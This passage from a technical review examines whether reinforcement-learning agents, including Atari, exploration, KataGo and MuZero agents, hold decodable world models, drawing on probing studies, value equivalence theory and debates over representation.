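| Lambrechts and colleagues | The whole network | Information about the belief | Rank correlation 0.30 to 0.67 |
| Allchin, new automata | The whole network | Hidden state | 26 of the 28 successes had a recovered state |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only the layers above a frozen encoder | Reward, expert action | Rank correlation 0.93 for the reward probe |
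| Gupta and colleagues, 3×3×3 cube | A network that had already learned from state labels or solutions | Colours of the squares | Linear correlation 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; it plans with a trained simulator | State and actions | Success varied by 43 points while probe scores barely changed |

The strongest correlations come from systems that got the information from something other than reward. Only the first two rows concern what agents learn from reward alone.

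### What a correlation can support

A strong correlation between probe accuracy and competence makes probe scores useful for predicting performance. On Allchin's new automata, a probe's failure to decode the state was a reliable sign that the agent would perform poorly. If the correlation holds among agents with the same task, design and amount of training, those factors are less likely to explain it. But it doesn't show whether representing the state made the agents competent or whether better training produced both. Researchers can test this more directly by changing how much state information an agent learns and measuring the effect on performance.

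A missing correlation is not much evidence against the good regulator claim. If every agent holds the state, as the four PushT versions all seem to, the probe score hardly varies and can't correlate with anything, even if the state is indispensable. For Claim 5, the agents that matter most are those with high performance and low recovery. Averages hide these agents, so besides the usual probe checks a study should report the following for each seed:

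1. Performance on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible score, including on episodes longer than those in training.
2. Probe recovery on the agent's own play and on a fixed set of episodes that is the same for every agent.
3. Recovery from the same network before reward training.
4. The amount of training at each measurement, with all checkpoints rather than the best one.
5. How often edits to the decoded state changed behaviour as predicted, compared with random edits.
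6. For a system that plans, how well its ranking of plans agreed with their real results.

Researchers should then compute the correlation separately for each task and stage of training. Five seeds are too few, because a rank correlation of 0.9 would have a two-sided p-value of 0.08, and only a perfect match in order would pass the usual 5% test. Finding no competent agent that lacks the state is also convincing only if many competent agents were tested. If none of 28 independently trained, competent agents lacked the state, the true rate of exceptions could still be about 10%.

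## Agents that perform well with little decodable state

One capable agent that clearly lacked a model would refute Claim 5. Few of Allchin's automata are candidates, since high reward without a recovered state "occurs but is rare", according to the paper's abstract. Two older experiments look more damaging to the claim. In each, agents learned from reward and most did well, but probes of their activations did no better than a simple baseline.

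### Exploring a room on reward alone

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, trained agents to explore an L-shaped room in a 3D simulator. In each episode, the room contained a new arrangement of objects of 50 kinds, such as chairs, teddies and rockets, in 10 colours. The agent had a first-person camera and earned a reward of 1 for each object it visited for the first time. Once it had visited them all, it could collect the rewards again.

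All the agents had the same kind of recurrent memory. One group learned from reward alone. A second group, SimCore, also learned to generate the camera images that would follow a series of its own actions. A third, action-conditional CPC, learned to tell the true future image from decoys. The probe was another recurrent network that started from the agent's memory at the end of an episode, took in a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and produced a one-word answer. Training the probe did not change the agent.

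Das and colleagues added two controls. One agent received blank images, so a decoder could use only regularities in the questions. Another learned to answer the questions as well as to explore, which shows what the network could have stored. The table gives percentage accuracy over three training runs.

| Agent | All questions | Shape of the object of a given colour | Colour of a given object | Colour of the object near another | Number of objects of a given colour |
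|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 29 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 24 |
| Reward only | 31 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 38 |
| Reward and CPC | 32 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 39 |
| Reward and SimCore | 60 | 72 | 81 | 59 | 57 |
| Reward and the questions themselves | 63 | 96 | 81 | 72 | 57 |

The reward-only agents visited every object in the room more than once, so they had seen what they needed to answer the questions. Yet the decoder could not name shapes or colours from their memory. Giving the decoder more computation improved its answers from SimCore's memory but not from theirs. The agents ranked in the same order in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, without any retuning.

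This null result is more convincing than most, because the same probe succeeded on another agent and the same network could hold the answers. But the reward was the same for a red chair as for a blue teddy, so by Claim 4 the agent did not need to remember the colours. To explore well, an agent has to find objects and avoid the ones it has recently visited, and none of the questions covered that. The reward-only agents clearly beat the blank-image control only on counting questions, by 10 points for kinds of object and 14 for colours. That may be because the rewards return only after the agent has visited every object, so the number of objects matters to the task. Das and colleagues did not test this explanation.

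The CPC agents show that a probe can miss information in an agent's memory. Like SimCore, they earned more reward than the reward-only agents, but they answered questions no better than the reward-only agents did. When Das and colleagues trained a different decoder to redraw the room from above, it made smaller errors from the CPC agents' memory than from the reward-only agents'. The CPC agents' memory therefore held information about the layout that the question decoder could not turn into answers.

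So the study counts against one reading of Claim 5, that a capable agent models its surroundings in general. It leaves open whether the agents had a narrower model of where the unvisited objects were. Later experiments only partly fit this distinction between general and narrower models. The blind navigators developed the floor plans that their task made useful, but position could not be decoded from the ForageWorld agents trained on reward alone.

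### Atari agents that score below an untrained network

In an appendix to their Atari paper, Anand and colleagues made what they call a first attempt at examining the features of reward-trained agents. They trained a network with PPO for 50 million frames on each of the 22 games, then trained linear probes to read object positions, the game score and other variables from its features. The probes' F1 score, averaged over the games, was 0.27, compared with 0.11 for always guessing the most common value and 0.38 for probes on an untrained network.

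| Game | Agent's mean score in the game | Most common value | Untrained network | Trained agent | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The trained agent's probe score was lower than the untrained network's in 20 games, equal in one, and higher only in Tennis, where the agent was losing. Five of the agents were not competent, as they failed to score above zero in their games. Leaving them out hardly changes the comparison, with average probe scores of 0.26 for the trained agents and 0.35 for the untrained networks.

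Pong is the most striking case because the agent's score of 21 is the highest possible. An agent that never lets the ball past must be responding to the ball's position. But the linear probe had to predict the exact value of each variable out of 256 possibilities, and playing Pong well requires much less information. If the ball is 20 rows below the paddle, the right move is down, whether the ball is at row 60 or row 120. A network that computed only the difference between the two heights could play well even if a probe for either height failed. This agent may work that way, and a probe for the difference would test that guess.

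The state was also visible on the screen. An untrained network's output mixes together everything in the picture, while training on reward can discard whatever doesn't help to choose an action. This doesn't hurt the agent, since the next frame shows the ball again. Anand and colleagues warn that their results are preliminary and need thorough investigation over different policies and models. They used one training algorithm, one network design and no nonlinear probe. In later work on Sokoban agents, by contrast, linear probes could decode the agents' planned moves even though the whole board was in view.

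### A corridor that needs no memory

A *memoryless* policy chooses each action using only the current observation. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, note that the best policy for a partially observable task generally depends on the whole history. In some tasks, though, the current observation may be enough to choose the best action, so an optimal agent can have no memory.

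In a corridor of five squares, an agent always starts at the west end, and a door stands at the east end. The four squares before the door look identical, so the agent can't observe which one it is in. It can move east or try to pick something up. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the door gives 20. An agent that always moves east earns 16, the highest possible total, without storing anything about its position in memory.

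Suppose the third square now holds an invisible key, and the agent gets the door's reward only if it carries the key. "Always east" earns −4. A memoryless agent can do better if, at each step, it tries to pick something up with probability p and otherwise moves east. It then gets the key with probability p and needs 4/(1 − p) steps on average, so it earns 20p − 4/(1 − p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.55, where it earns 2.1. An agent with a memory can count its steps, pick up the key on the third square and earn 15.

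| Task | Agent | Expected reward | Best possible probe accuracy for position | Probe recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | Always east, no memory | 16 | 25% | 0 |
| Reach the door | Counts every step | 16 | 100% | 1 |
| Bring the key | Best random mixture, no memory | 2.1 | 25% | 0 |
| Bring the key | Counter with three values | 15 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Bring the key | Counts every step | 15 | 100% | 1 |

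The three-value counter starts at 0 and goes up by one with each move. At 2 the agent picks up the key and the counter returns to 0. The memory is then the same on the first square as on the third square with the key in hand, and the same on the second square as on the fourth. These confusions are harmless because the right action is "east" in all four situations. The agent performs perfectly, yet no probe could recover more than a third of the position from its memory. The key task requires memory, but that memory does not have to distinguish every state.

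Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier that gives some evidence of how often real tasks resemble the first corridor. Cohen and Parmentier computed memoryless policies for a large collection of benchmark problems. In 60% of the problems, these policies came within 20% of the best value any policy could achieve. A benchmark's partial observability therefore doesn't show that an agent needs to remember much.

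Van Zuijlen and Antunes also allow a policy to use a different rule at each time step. In the corridor, such a policy would fetch the key every time without memory by moving twice, picking up the key, and moving twice more. A clock outside the agent would count the steps.

### When the environment holds the record

A clock is a simple case of memory outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) offers a general theory of such memory. It defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. In the paper's example, a reader who marks her place by folding the corner of a page can be certain, when she sees the fold, that she once saw that page unfolded.

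Their theorem concerns a history H that contains an artifact. It holds that one can delete an observation from H, leaving a shorter history H′, without losing any information about what the agent will observe next. The proof splits the information into two parts:

information in H = information in H′ + what the deleted observation adds to H′

The second part is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines the deleted observation. This requires the artifact to determine when the earlier observation happened, not only that it happened. A folded corner alone doesn't show when the page was flat, so many everyday artifacts would save less than the theorem suggests.

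In the experiments, agents learned by Q-learning to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Every square had its own faint pattern of noise, and the agent saw at most the nearest nine squares. Martin and colleagues varied what was drawn on the floor and the number of weights the agent used to compute each action's value. The table gives total reward, averaged over 30 runs.

| On the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
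|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| A fixed random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights did as well as one with 400 weights and no path. But the experimenters drew that path, so it works more like a signpost than a memory. The agent's own trail is the real test, and its effect was much smaller. Martin and colleagues count memory as externalised when a smaller agent with the artifact significantly outperforms a larger one without it. The trail met this standard only at 256 weights, partly because the agent without a trail happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256. The trail helped a little at every size, but at 256 weights the agent with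 a trail beat the one without by about 1.4 standard errors.

"Capacity" here means the number of weights, and none of these agents had a recurrent memory. The smaller linear agents also received a smaller part of the image. The experiments therefore show that marks on the floor can make a good policy simpler to represent, but not that an agent with a working memory would record its past on the floor instead of in that memory. An agent that did so would mislead a researcher who probed only its internal state.

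A task without visible marks gives the opposite result. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) used a grid with an invisible path, on which a wrong step sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode, so the agent can learn it by trial and error if it remembers its mistakes. They compared five recurrent designs with a memoryless network, with ten runs of each, and tested a bonus for observations new to the episode.

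| Network | Success with reward for reaching the goal only | With the novelty bonus E3B |
|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% |
| Memoryless | 6% | 0% |

The bonus greatly helped some networks with memory, but nothing Malegaonkar and colleagues tried raised the memoryless network above 6%. They leave open whether the bonus changed what the memories encode, so their result concerns whether memory is needed, not how decodable it is. The memoryless network is still a useful control, because if one matches the recurrent network on some task, a null result from probing the recurrent network's memory is unsurprising.

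### Brooks's robots and the steam-engine governor

Philosophers and roboticists debated such agents long before anyone probed them. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that a robot should use the world as its own model. Richens and colleagues take his view to be that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. The first corridor and the visible trail are small examples that support this view, while the invisible path is a small example that counts against it.

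Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because an agent could satisfy it without any explicit representation that a probe could find. But the theorem implies that even such an agent, if it is general, must carry some information about how its world works.

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the example of James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The imaginary device manipulates representations.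 He argued that Watt's doesn't, because the arm angle and the engine speed continuously influence each other, and they match neatly only when the engine is running steadily.

William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the arm angle does stand for the speed. It carries information about the speed, and the linkage uses that information to set the valve. Any explanation of why the governor works has to mention this. On his account, a representation needs something that uses it but needn't be a symbol in a calculation.

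A probe would support Bechtel on the facts. In an idealised governor with arms of length L, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (Lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With half-metre arms, that is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and 60 degrees at 60 turns. A probe given the angle could read off the speed almost perfectly during steady running. It would do worse while the speed was changing, because the arms lag behind and then overshoot, and this is van Gelder's point about equilibrium. But a probe that also received the arms' velocity and acceleration could recover the speed even then, since the equation of motion for the arms ties all of these quantities together.

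The intervention would succeed too, because lifting the arms by hand would close the valve and slow the engine, as Bechtel's account predicts. The governor therefore passes both tests from the Sokoban experiments, but only for one variable, speed. Passing means less here because the spindle feeds speed directly into the arms.

The probe would recover less about the rest of the engine. If the boiler pressure never changed, the settled angle would also reveal the load, since a heavier load needs a wider valve and hence lower arms. If pressure and load both varied, the angle alone could not determine both. Nor does the angle show how quickly the engine would respond to a change in the valve, though whoever built the linkage may have used that knowledge.

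Bechtel and van Gelder can both be partly right, because the governor has and uses a state representation but has no world model in the strict sense of a decodable transition function. Under the strict definition, it refutes Claim 5 as a statement about every good controller, but it can't refute the claim for agents with harder tasks. It also isn't a perfect regulator, because the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. Either way, the governor doesn't refute Claim 2. It is one of the many systems that Virgo and colleagues expect to fall between a doorstop and a detective, and to rely partly on the dynamics of their surroundings.

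### Superhuman play with a blind spot

An agent can also be competent on ordinary inputs and fail on others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by steering the game towards groups of stones that join up in a ring, which KataGo misjudges and loses. The attack works even when KataGo makes ten million search visits per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's developers then trained it against the attack, but the researchers trained a stronger attacker that still beat the defended version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three kinds of defence and found that none held up against newly trained attackers. KataGo has the full board state and searches with the exact rules, so it has both the state and the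 transition function. Its mistake is about whether a certain kind of group is safe, which ordinary games seldom test. A probe for that variable might do well on normal positions and fail on rings. The low regret that Claims 3 and 4 require is therefore always low regret on some set of situations, and a theorem proved for one set does not establish anything about others.

### How to read a null result

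When an agent performs well but a probe fails to recover the state, there are five possible explanations. Checking them in this order saves effort.

1. **The task doesn't need the state.** Train a memoryless network on the same task, or compute the best memoryless policy if the task is small enough. If it does as well as the agent, the null result counts against Claim 5 as a statement about every capable controller, but only for tasks as easy as this one. Claim 4 predicts the null result.
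2. **The task needs something coarser or different.** Work out which histories call for different actions, merge the rest, and probe for the merged groups. For the exploring agents, that means asking which objects the agent has visited instead of what colour they are. If the new probe succeeds, the agent has what Claim 4 requires. The null result then counts only against the version of Claim 5 in which the agent models the whole environment. Agents with value-equivalent models also belong here.
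3. **The state is in the observation.** Blank out the input for a few steps, as far as the task allows, and see whether the agent carries on sensibly. If it fails at once, it was looking the answer up each time. This counts against the idea that the agent stores a model. It leaves Claim 4 alone, because a memory needn't repeat what the agent can see.
4. **The state is outside the agent.** Look for a clock, a trail, or a posture like that of the robot that leans towards the signal. Remove it or scramble it, and compare the drop in performance with the effect of a similar disturbance elsewhere. If the agent depends on it, Claim 5 fails for the agent as drawn, and Claim 4's premise that memory is the only route from past to action is false. A defender may redraw the boundary so that the trail counts as part of the agent, but should do so before seeing the probe results.
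5. **The probe is too weak.** Go back to the probe checklist, then wipe the memory partway through an episode. If performance collapses, the memory held something the task required, even if no probe has read it.

None of the five touches Claims 1 to 3, which make no direct prediction about probes.

The theorem behind Claim 4 implies that a low-regret agent must store in memory any distinction that its task requires and that neither the present observation nor anything else outside the agent supplies. If a null result survives the first four checks, the probe has therefore missed something. That would count against the word "decodable" in Claim 5, and would be a reason to build a better probe before concluding that the agent has no model.

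## Partial models: what MuZero-style agents learn

Most of the agents on which probes failed in the last section had no component that their designers called a model, so those negative results may have been correct. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a harder case because one of its networks serves as a transition function, which the program runs many times before every move. A probe for the state of the game could still fail on MuZero, because its training never requires the model's states to match the real ones.

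### Encode, unroll, predict, search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead using the exact rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which looks ahead without those rules. MuZero chooses each move in four steps.

1. The representation network h turns the past observations, such as the board or the latest frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers, the internal state s⁰.
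2. The dynamics network g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. Repeating this step *unrolls* the model several moves into the future without any new observation.
3. The prediction network f takes each internal state and returns a value and a policy, which here is a probability for each action.
4. A tree search repeats steps 2 and 3 for many sequences of actions, favouring those that look good so far. MuZero then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

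In symbols:

s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its start, and unrolls the model for five steps along the actions the agent really took. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + a penalty on large weights

MuZero is trained so that its predicted reward matches the reward the agent received, its policy matches the moves the search favored, and its value matches the result of the game or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. No term in the loss compares an internal state with the real state, with the next observation, or with the internal state that the representation function h would produce from that observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal states are "free to represent state in whatever way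 is relevant" to predicting values and policies.

MuZero's partial model was enough to match AlphaZero at all three board games and to beat the best earlier Atari agent, which was model-free, in 42 of 57 games. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, with no search, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

### A wrong model with the right values

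Suppose an action leads to state x or state y, each with probability one half. Under policy A, both states are worth 10, so the action is worth 10. A model that always predicts x also gives 10. Under policy B, x is worth 4 and y is worth 10, so the action is worth 7, but the always-x model gives 4.

| Model's probability of x | Action's value under policy A | Action's value under policy B |
|---|---|---|
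| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 10 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

A model can match policy A with any probability q, but matching policy B as well requires q = 1/2, the only solution to 4q + 10(1 − q) = 7.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave value equivalence its formal definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman update* of a state s is the average, over the actions π might take and the states that might follow, of the reward plus the discounted number for the next state:

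T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor. Write T̃_π for the same calculation with the model's rewards and transition probabilities in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the acceptable set, and that it never removes the true one. They also bound how much freedom remains. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, each of which adds something the others do not, the number of free dimensions in the transition function is at most

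|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions starts with 1,900 free dimensions, because the next-state probabilities for each of the 100 state-action pairs must sum to 1.

| Policies to match | Functions to match | Free dimensions left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,600 |

Five policies are enough here if, for every state and action, one of them always takes that action in that state. A single policy leaves the model most of its freedom however many functions are added, since it may never take the other actions. When no freedom remains, the only possible model is the true transition function. Letcher and colleagues' result about recovering a model from action values describes the same narrowing of possible models from the opposite direction, with goals in place of functions.

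A looser requirement on the model helps an agent with limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues tested this on small tasks, including a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object. They limited model complexity, then used data from random play to train a value-equivalent model, which had to match Bellman updates, and another model that had to predict the next state. Across 30 runs per setting, planning with the value-equivalent model gave better policies, especially when the limit was severe.

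### Many models remain even when every policy matches

Value equivalence still asks for more than planning needs, because the functions in V need not be the values of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, drop these functions and ask only that the model give the right total value to each policy. The acceptable set is then

M∞(Π) = { models for which ṽ_π = v_π, for every π in Π }

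where v_π is the policy's real value in each state and ṽ_π is its value in the model. This set generally contains many models even if Π contains every possible policy. Any of them will do for planning, since a policy that is optimal in one of these models is optimal in the real environment too.

Some of the remaining freedom is harmless. If a lamp flickers on the wall of a maze and has no effect on reward, a model in which the lamp never changes still gives every policy its correct value, though a probe of that model for the lamp's next state would fail. Other errors can affect the agent's own movement. In a version of the four-room maze with random moves, Grimm and colleagues found a model with the right value for every policy in which the agent often moves diagonally, which the real maze doesn't allow. The errors in where the agent goes cancel out in the values. Both examples use a single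 reward function, whereas the proof of the many-goals theorem recovers the transition function by changing the goal.

The planning guarantee requires the model to match the value of every deterministic policy. If Π leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it and lead the planner to choose a worse one. For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, and assuming that value errors are reasonably smooth, Grimm and colleagues prove that a small loss implies a small proper value equivalence error for one policy, the one that collected the data. Adding a loss term for stored past policies slightly improved the median score on the 57 Atari games.

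The original dynamics network is also limited because it is deterministic, so a given internal state and action always lead to the same next internal state. It could still value the action above at 7 under policy B by producing an internal state worth 7 that corresponds to neither x nor y. This becomes a problem when the right next move depends on whether x or y occurred.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to face x or y. Moving left earns 10 in x and nothing in y, and moving right does the reverse. An agent that looks before it moves goes left in x and right in y, so every move in its records earned 10. A deterministic model trained on these records will predict 10 for either move. That is correct for the agent's own policy, but a policy that always moves left would earn only 5 on average.

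### Policies unlike the agent's own

These arguments suggest that MuZero's model should be reliable for the agent's usual play and less reliable otherwise. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using three fully observable games without randomness, where the problem with x and y could not arise. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

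Their error measure compares the reward a sequence of actions earns with the reward the model predicts for it. For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which training unrolls the model. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

Jinke He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of a fixed length (in Cart Pole, all 256 sequences of eight moves) and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error, in all three games and at every stage of training they examined.

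To improve, an agent needs a model it can use to identify policies better than its current one. He et al. therefore used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards there.

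### How the policy prior hides the errors

If the model is this unreliable, it is puzzling that planning with it works. MuZero's search decides which action to try next by computing a score for each one and taking the highest:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a so far, N(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is about 1.25. P(a), the *policy prior*, is the probability the policy network assigns to the action. Because that network learns to copy the search's earlier choices, it favours the kind of play the model was trained on.

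Suppose the search has made 16 tries, 15 of one action and one of another. The table shows the second part of the score, a bonus for exploring.

| Policy prior | Bonus for the action tried 15 times | Bonus for the action tried once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1, from the policy network | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, uniform | 0.16 | 1.25 |

The learned prior makes the search unlikely to return to the unusual action, whereas a uniform prior makes it return immediately, to states where the model is less accurate.

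He et al. ran the search with a uniform prior and with the learned prior, using either the learned model or the real environment's rules. With the uniform prior, the learned model gave some useful guidance in Cart Pole, though far less than the real rules did, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, planning with the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the real rules did, and did not beat it in Breakout. They also tested the mechanism directly in Cart Pole, where the search made smaller prediction errors with the learned prior than with the uniform one.

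Two features of this experiment probably make the model look worse than it is in normal use. He and colleagues switched off MuZero's value network during the search and instead estimated values by making random moves inside the model. This put the model at a disadvantage against the real rules, because it predicts the results of random moves badly and the rules give them exactly. The networks for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were also tiny, with internal states of 8 and 10 numbers.

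Full-sized MuZero did better in Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times the search time used in training, it still matched AlphaZero searching with the exact rules. This fits He and colleagues' explanation, because the search used the learned prior and stayed near familiar play. He and colleagues also speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, with planning adding relatively little. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't test it against an agent without a model.

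### What the internal states look like

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the internal states directly. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real state has two parts, position and velocity. The internal state had four or eight numbers, which they projected into three dimensions and plotted.

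The representation network preserved most of the real state, but in distorted form. States with similar positions and velocities but very different values, because the car can't get quickly from one to the other, lay far apart in the internal space. The agent observes position and velocity at every step, so the unrolled states are more interesting than the encoded ones. Any information the unrolled states contain about later steps must come from the starting observation, the actions and whatever the network has learned about the environment.

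De Vries and colleagues compared two internal paths for the same successful drive. They produced one by encoding each real observation in turn, and the other by encoding only the first observation and unrolling the model along the car's actions. Both paths should represent the same drive, but across experiments they repeatedly passed through quite different regions of the internal space. A probe trained on encoded states might therefore fail on unrolled states, even if the unrolled states also determine the car's position. Researchers should train a separate probe on each kind of state.

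They also tried adding two loss terms, one that pulled the two paths together and another that required the model to reconstruct the observations. Both made the agents learn faster in MountainCar, where reward is rare, but every version reached the same final performance. Neither helped consistently in Cart Pole.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) took the reconstruction approach further. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, on Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board) and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Alongside each agent they trained a decoder to turn its internal states back into boards or screens.

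In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate after a few unrolled steps and blurry after 20. The Atari images deteriorated faster, particularly for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when it had just appeared in the network's input. Positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer reached, decoded less well in all five games.

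We can't tell from these results what plain MuZero represents, because the decoder's errors changed the agent's own weights during training, which pushes the internal state to preserve the picture. But in Breakout the researchers also varied how strongly the decoder's errors counted, which gives a useful comparison. In some versions they added a consistency term that, like the one de Vries and colleagues used, pulled unrolled states towards encoded ones.

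| Weight on the decoder's errors | Score without the consistency term | Score with it | Decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 | 384 | Mostly wrong |
| 15 | 351 | 382 | Mostly wrong |
| 25 | 331 | 359 | Much better |
| 35 | 367 | 359 | Much better |

An agent with no decoder, but with the consistency term, scored 383. Making the screen easier to decode therefore had no visible effect on performance. The poor images at low weights may partly reflect a poorly trained decoder rather than missing information, so the table doesn't prove that those agents lacked the state. The earlier study *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also found that a reconstruction loss improved the accuracy of MuZero's model but left its performance about the same.

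### Impossible positions and errors that cancel

MuZero's model is not constrained to follow the rules of a game. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found search trees in which a player put a stone on an occupied point, and others in which play continued after the game was over, including one where White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for such positions were blurry, as one would expect for positions that never occur in real games.

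However, the predicted value hardly changed and still indicated a win for Black. To check how general this was, the researchers took 500 games and unrolled the model for 100 steps past the end of each. The predicted values stayed accurate for about the first ten steps. Here the internal state corresponds to no legal position, but the value predicted from it is still correct, much as with the always-x model under policy A.

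Averaging also reduces the effect of value errors on the search when some are positive and others negative. An action's estimated value is the mean of the values at all the positions the search has examined beyond it. If four positions have errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, the error of their mean is only 0.025, whereas four errors of +0.2 average to 0.2. Guei and colleagues found that averaging over 15 or 30 unrolled steps greatly reduced the error in Go, where the model seems to overestimate about as often as it underestimates. Averaging made no difference in Pong, which suggests that the errors there mostly have the same sign, though they stayed within limits.

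They argue that if the average error for each action shrinks to zero, a standard form of tree search will still find the best move eventually. They assume this condition based on their measurements, and it doesn't hold everywhere. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations per move, possibly because the deeper parts of the tree added more error than information.

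### A predictor that learned from reward alone

MuZero's designers supplied the dynamics network and trained it on predictions of reward, value and policy. Freeman, Metz and Ha, in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019), had already tried something closer to Conant and Ashby's idea that a model can develop as a by-product of good regulation. At some steps they replaced their agent's real observation with the output of another network. They trained both networks on task reward, with no penalty for wrong predictions.

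The other network came to predict the missing observations, since the agent could act sensibly only if the substitutes were good enough. Its predictions remained imperfect, which is unsurprising because this kind of training penalizes a wrong prediction only if it leads to a worse action. The experiment is better evidence than MuZero that reward can produce a predictor, but the designers created the need for one and supplied a network that could become one. The experiment doesn't show that an agent with uninterrupted observations would develop anything similar.

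De Vries and colleagues borrowed the idea of withholding observations to test their trained MuZero agents. The agents saw the real state of MountainCar only at fixed intervals and relied on the unrolled model in between. All versions still solved the task with up to 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. Most got worse with longer gaps, and only one, which had the term that pulled the two paths together and an internal state of four numbers, coped with gaps of up to 200 steps. Each version was run only once. MountainCar also has no randomness once the car starts, so an agent could cover long gaps with a well-chosen series of moves, without accurately tracking where the car is.

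### A model of what, and for which policies

An agent can thus contain an explicit model, use it for every decision, and still fail a state probe. If MuZero learned the always-x model, a probe of the unrolled state could predict whether x or y would occur no better than guessing. The opposite can also happen, since the probe scores of the latent world models described earlier stayed high while their planning success varied widely.

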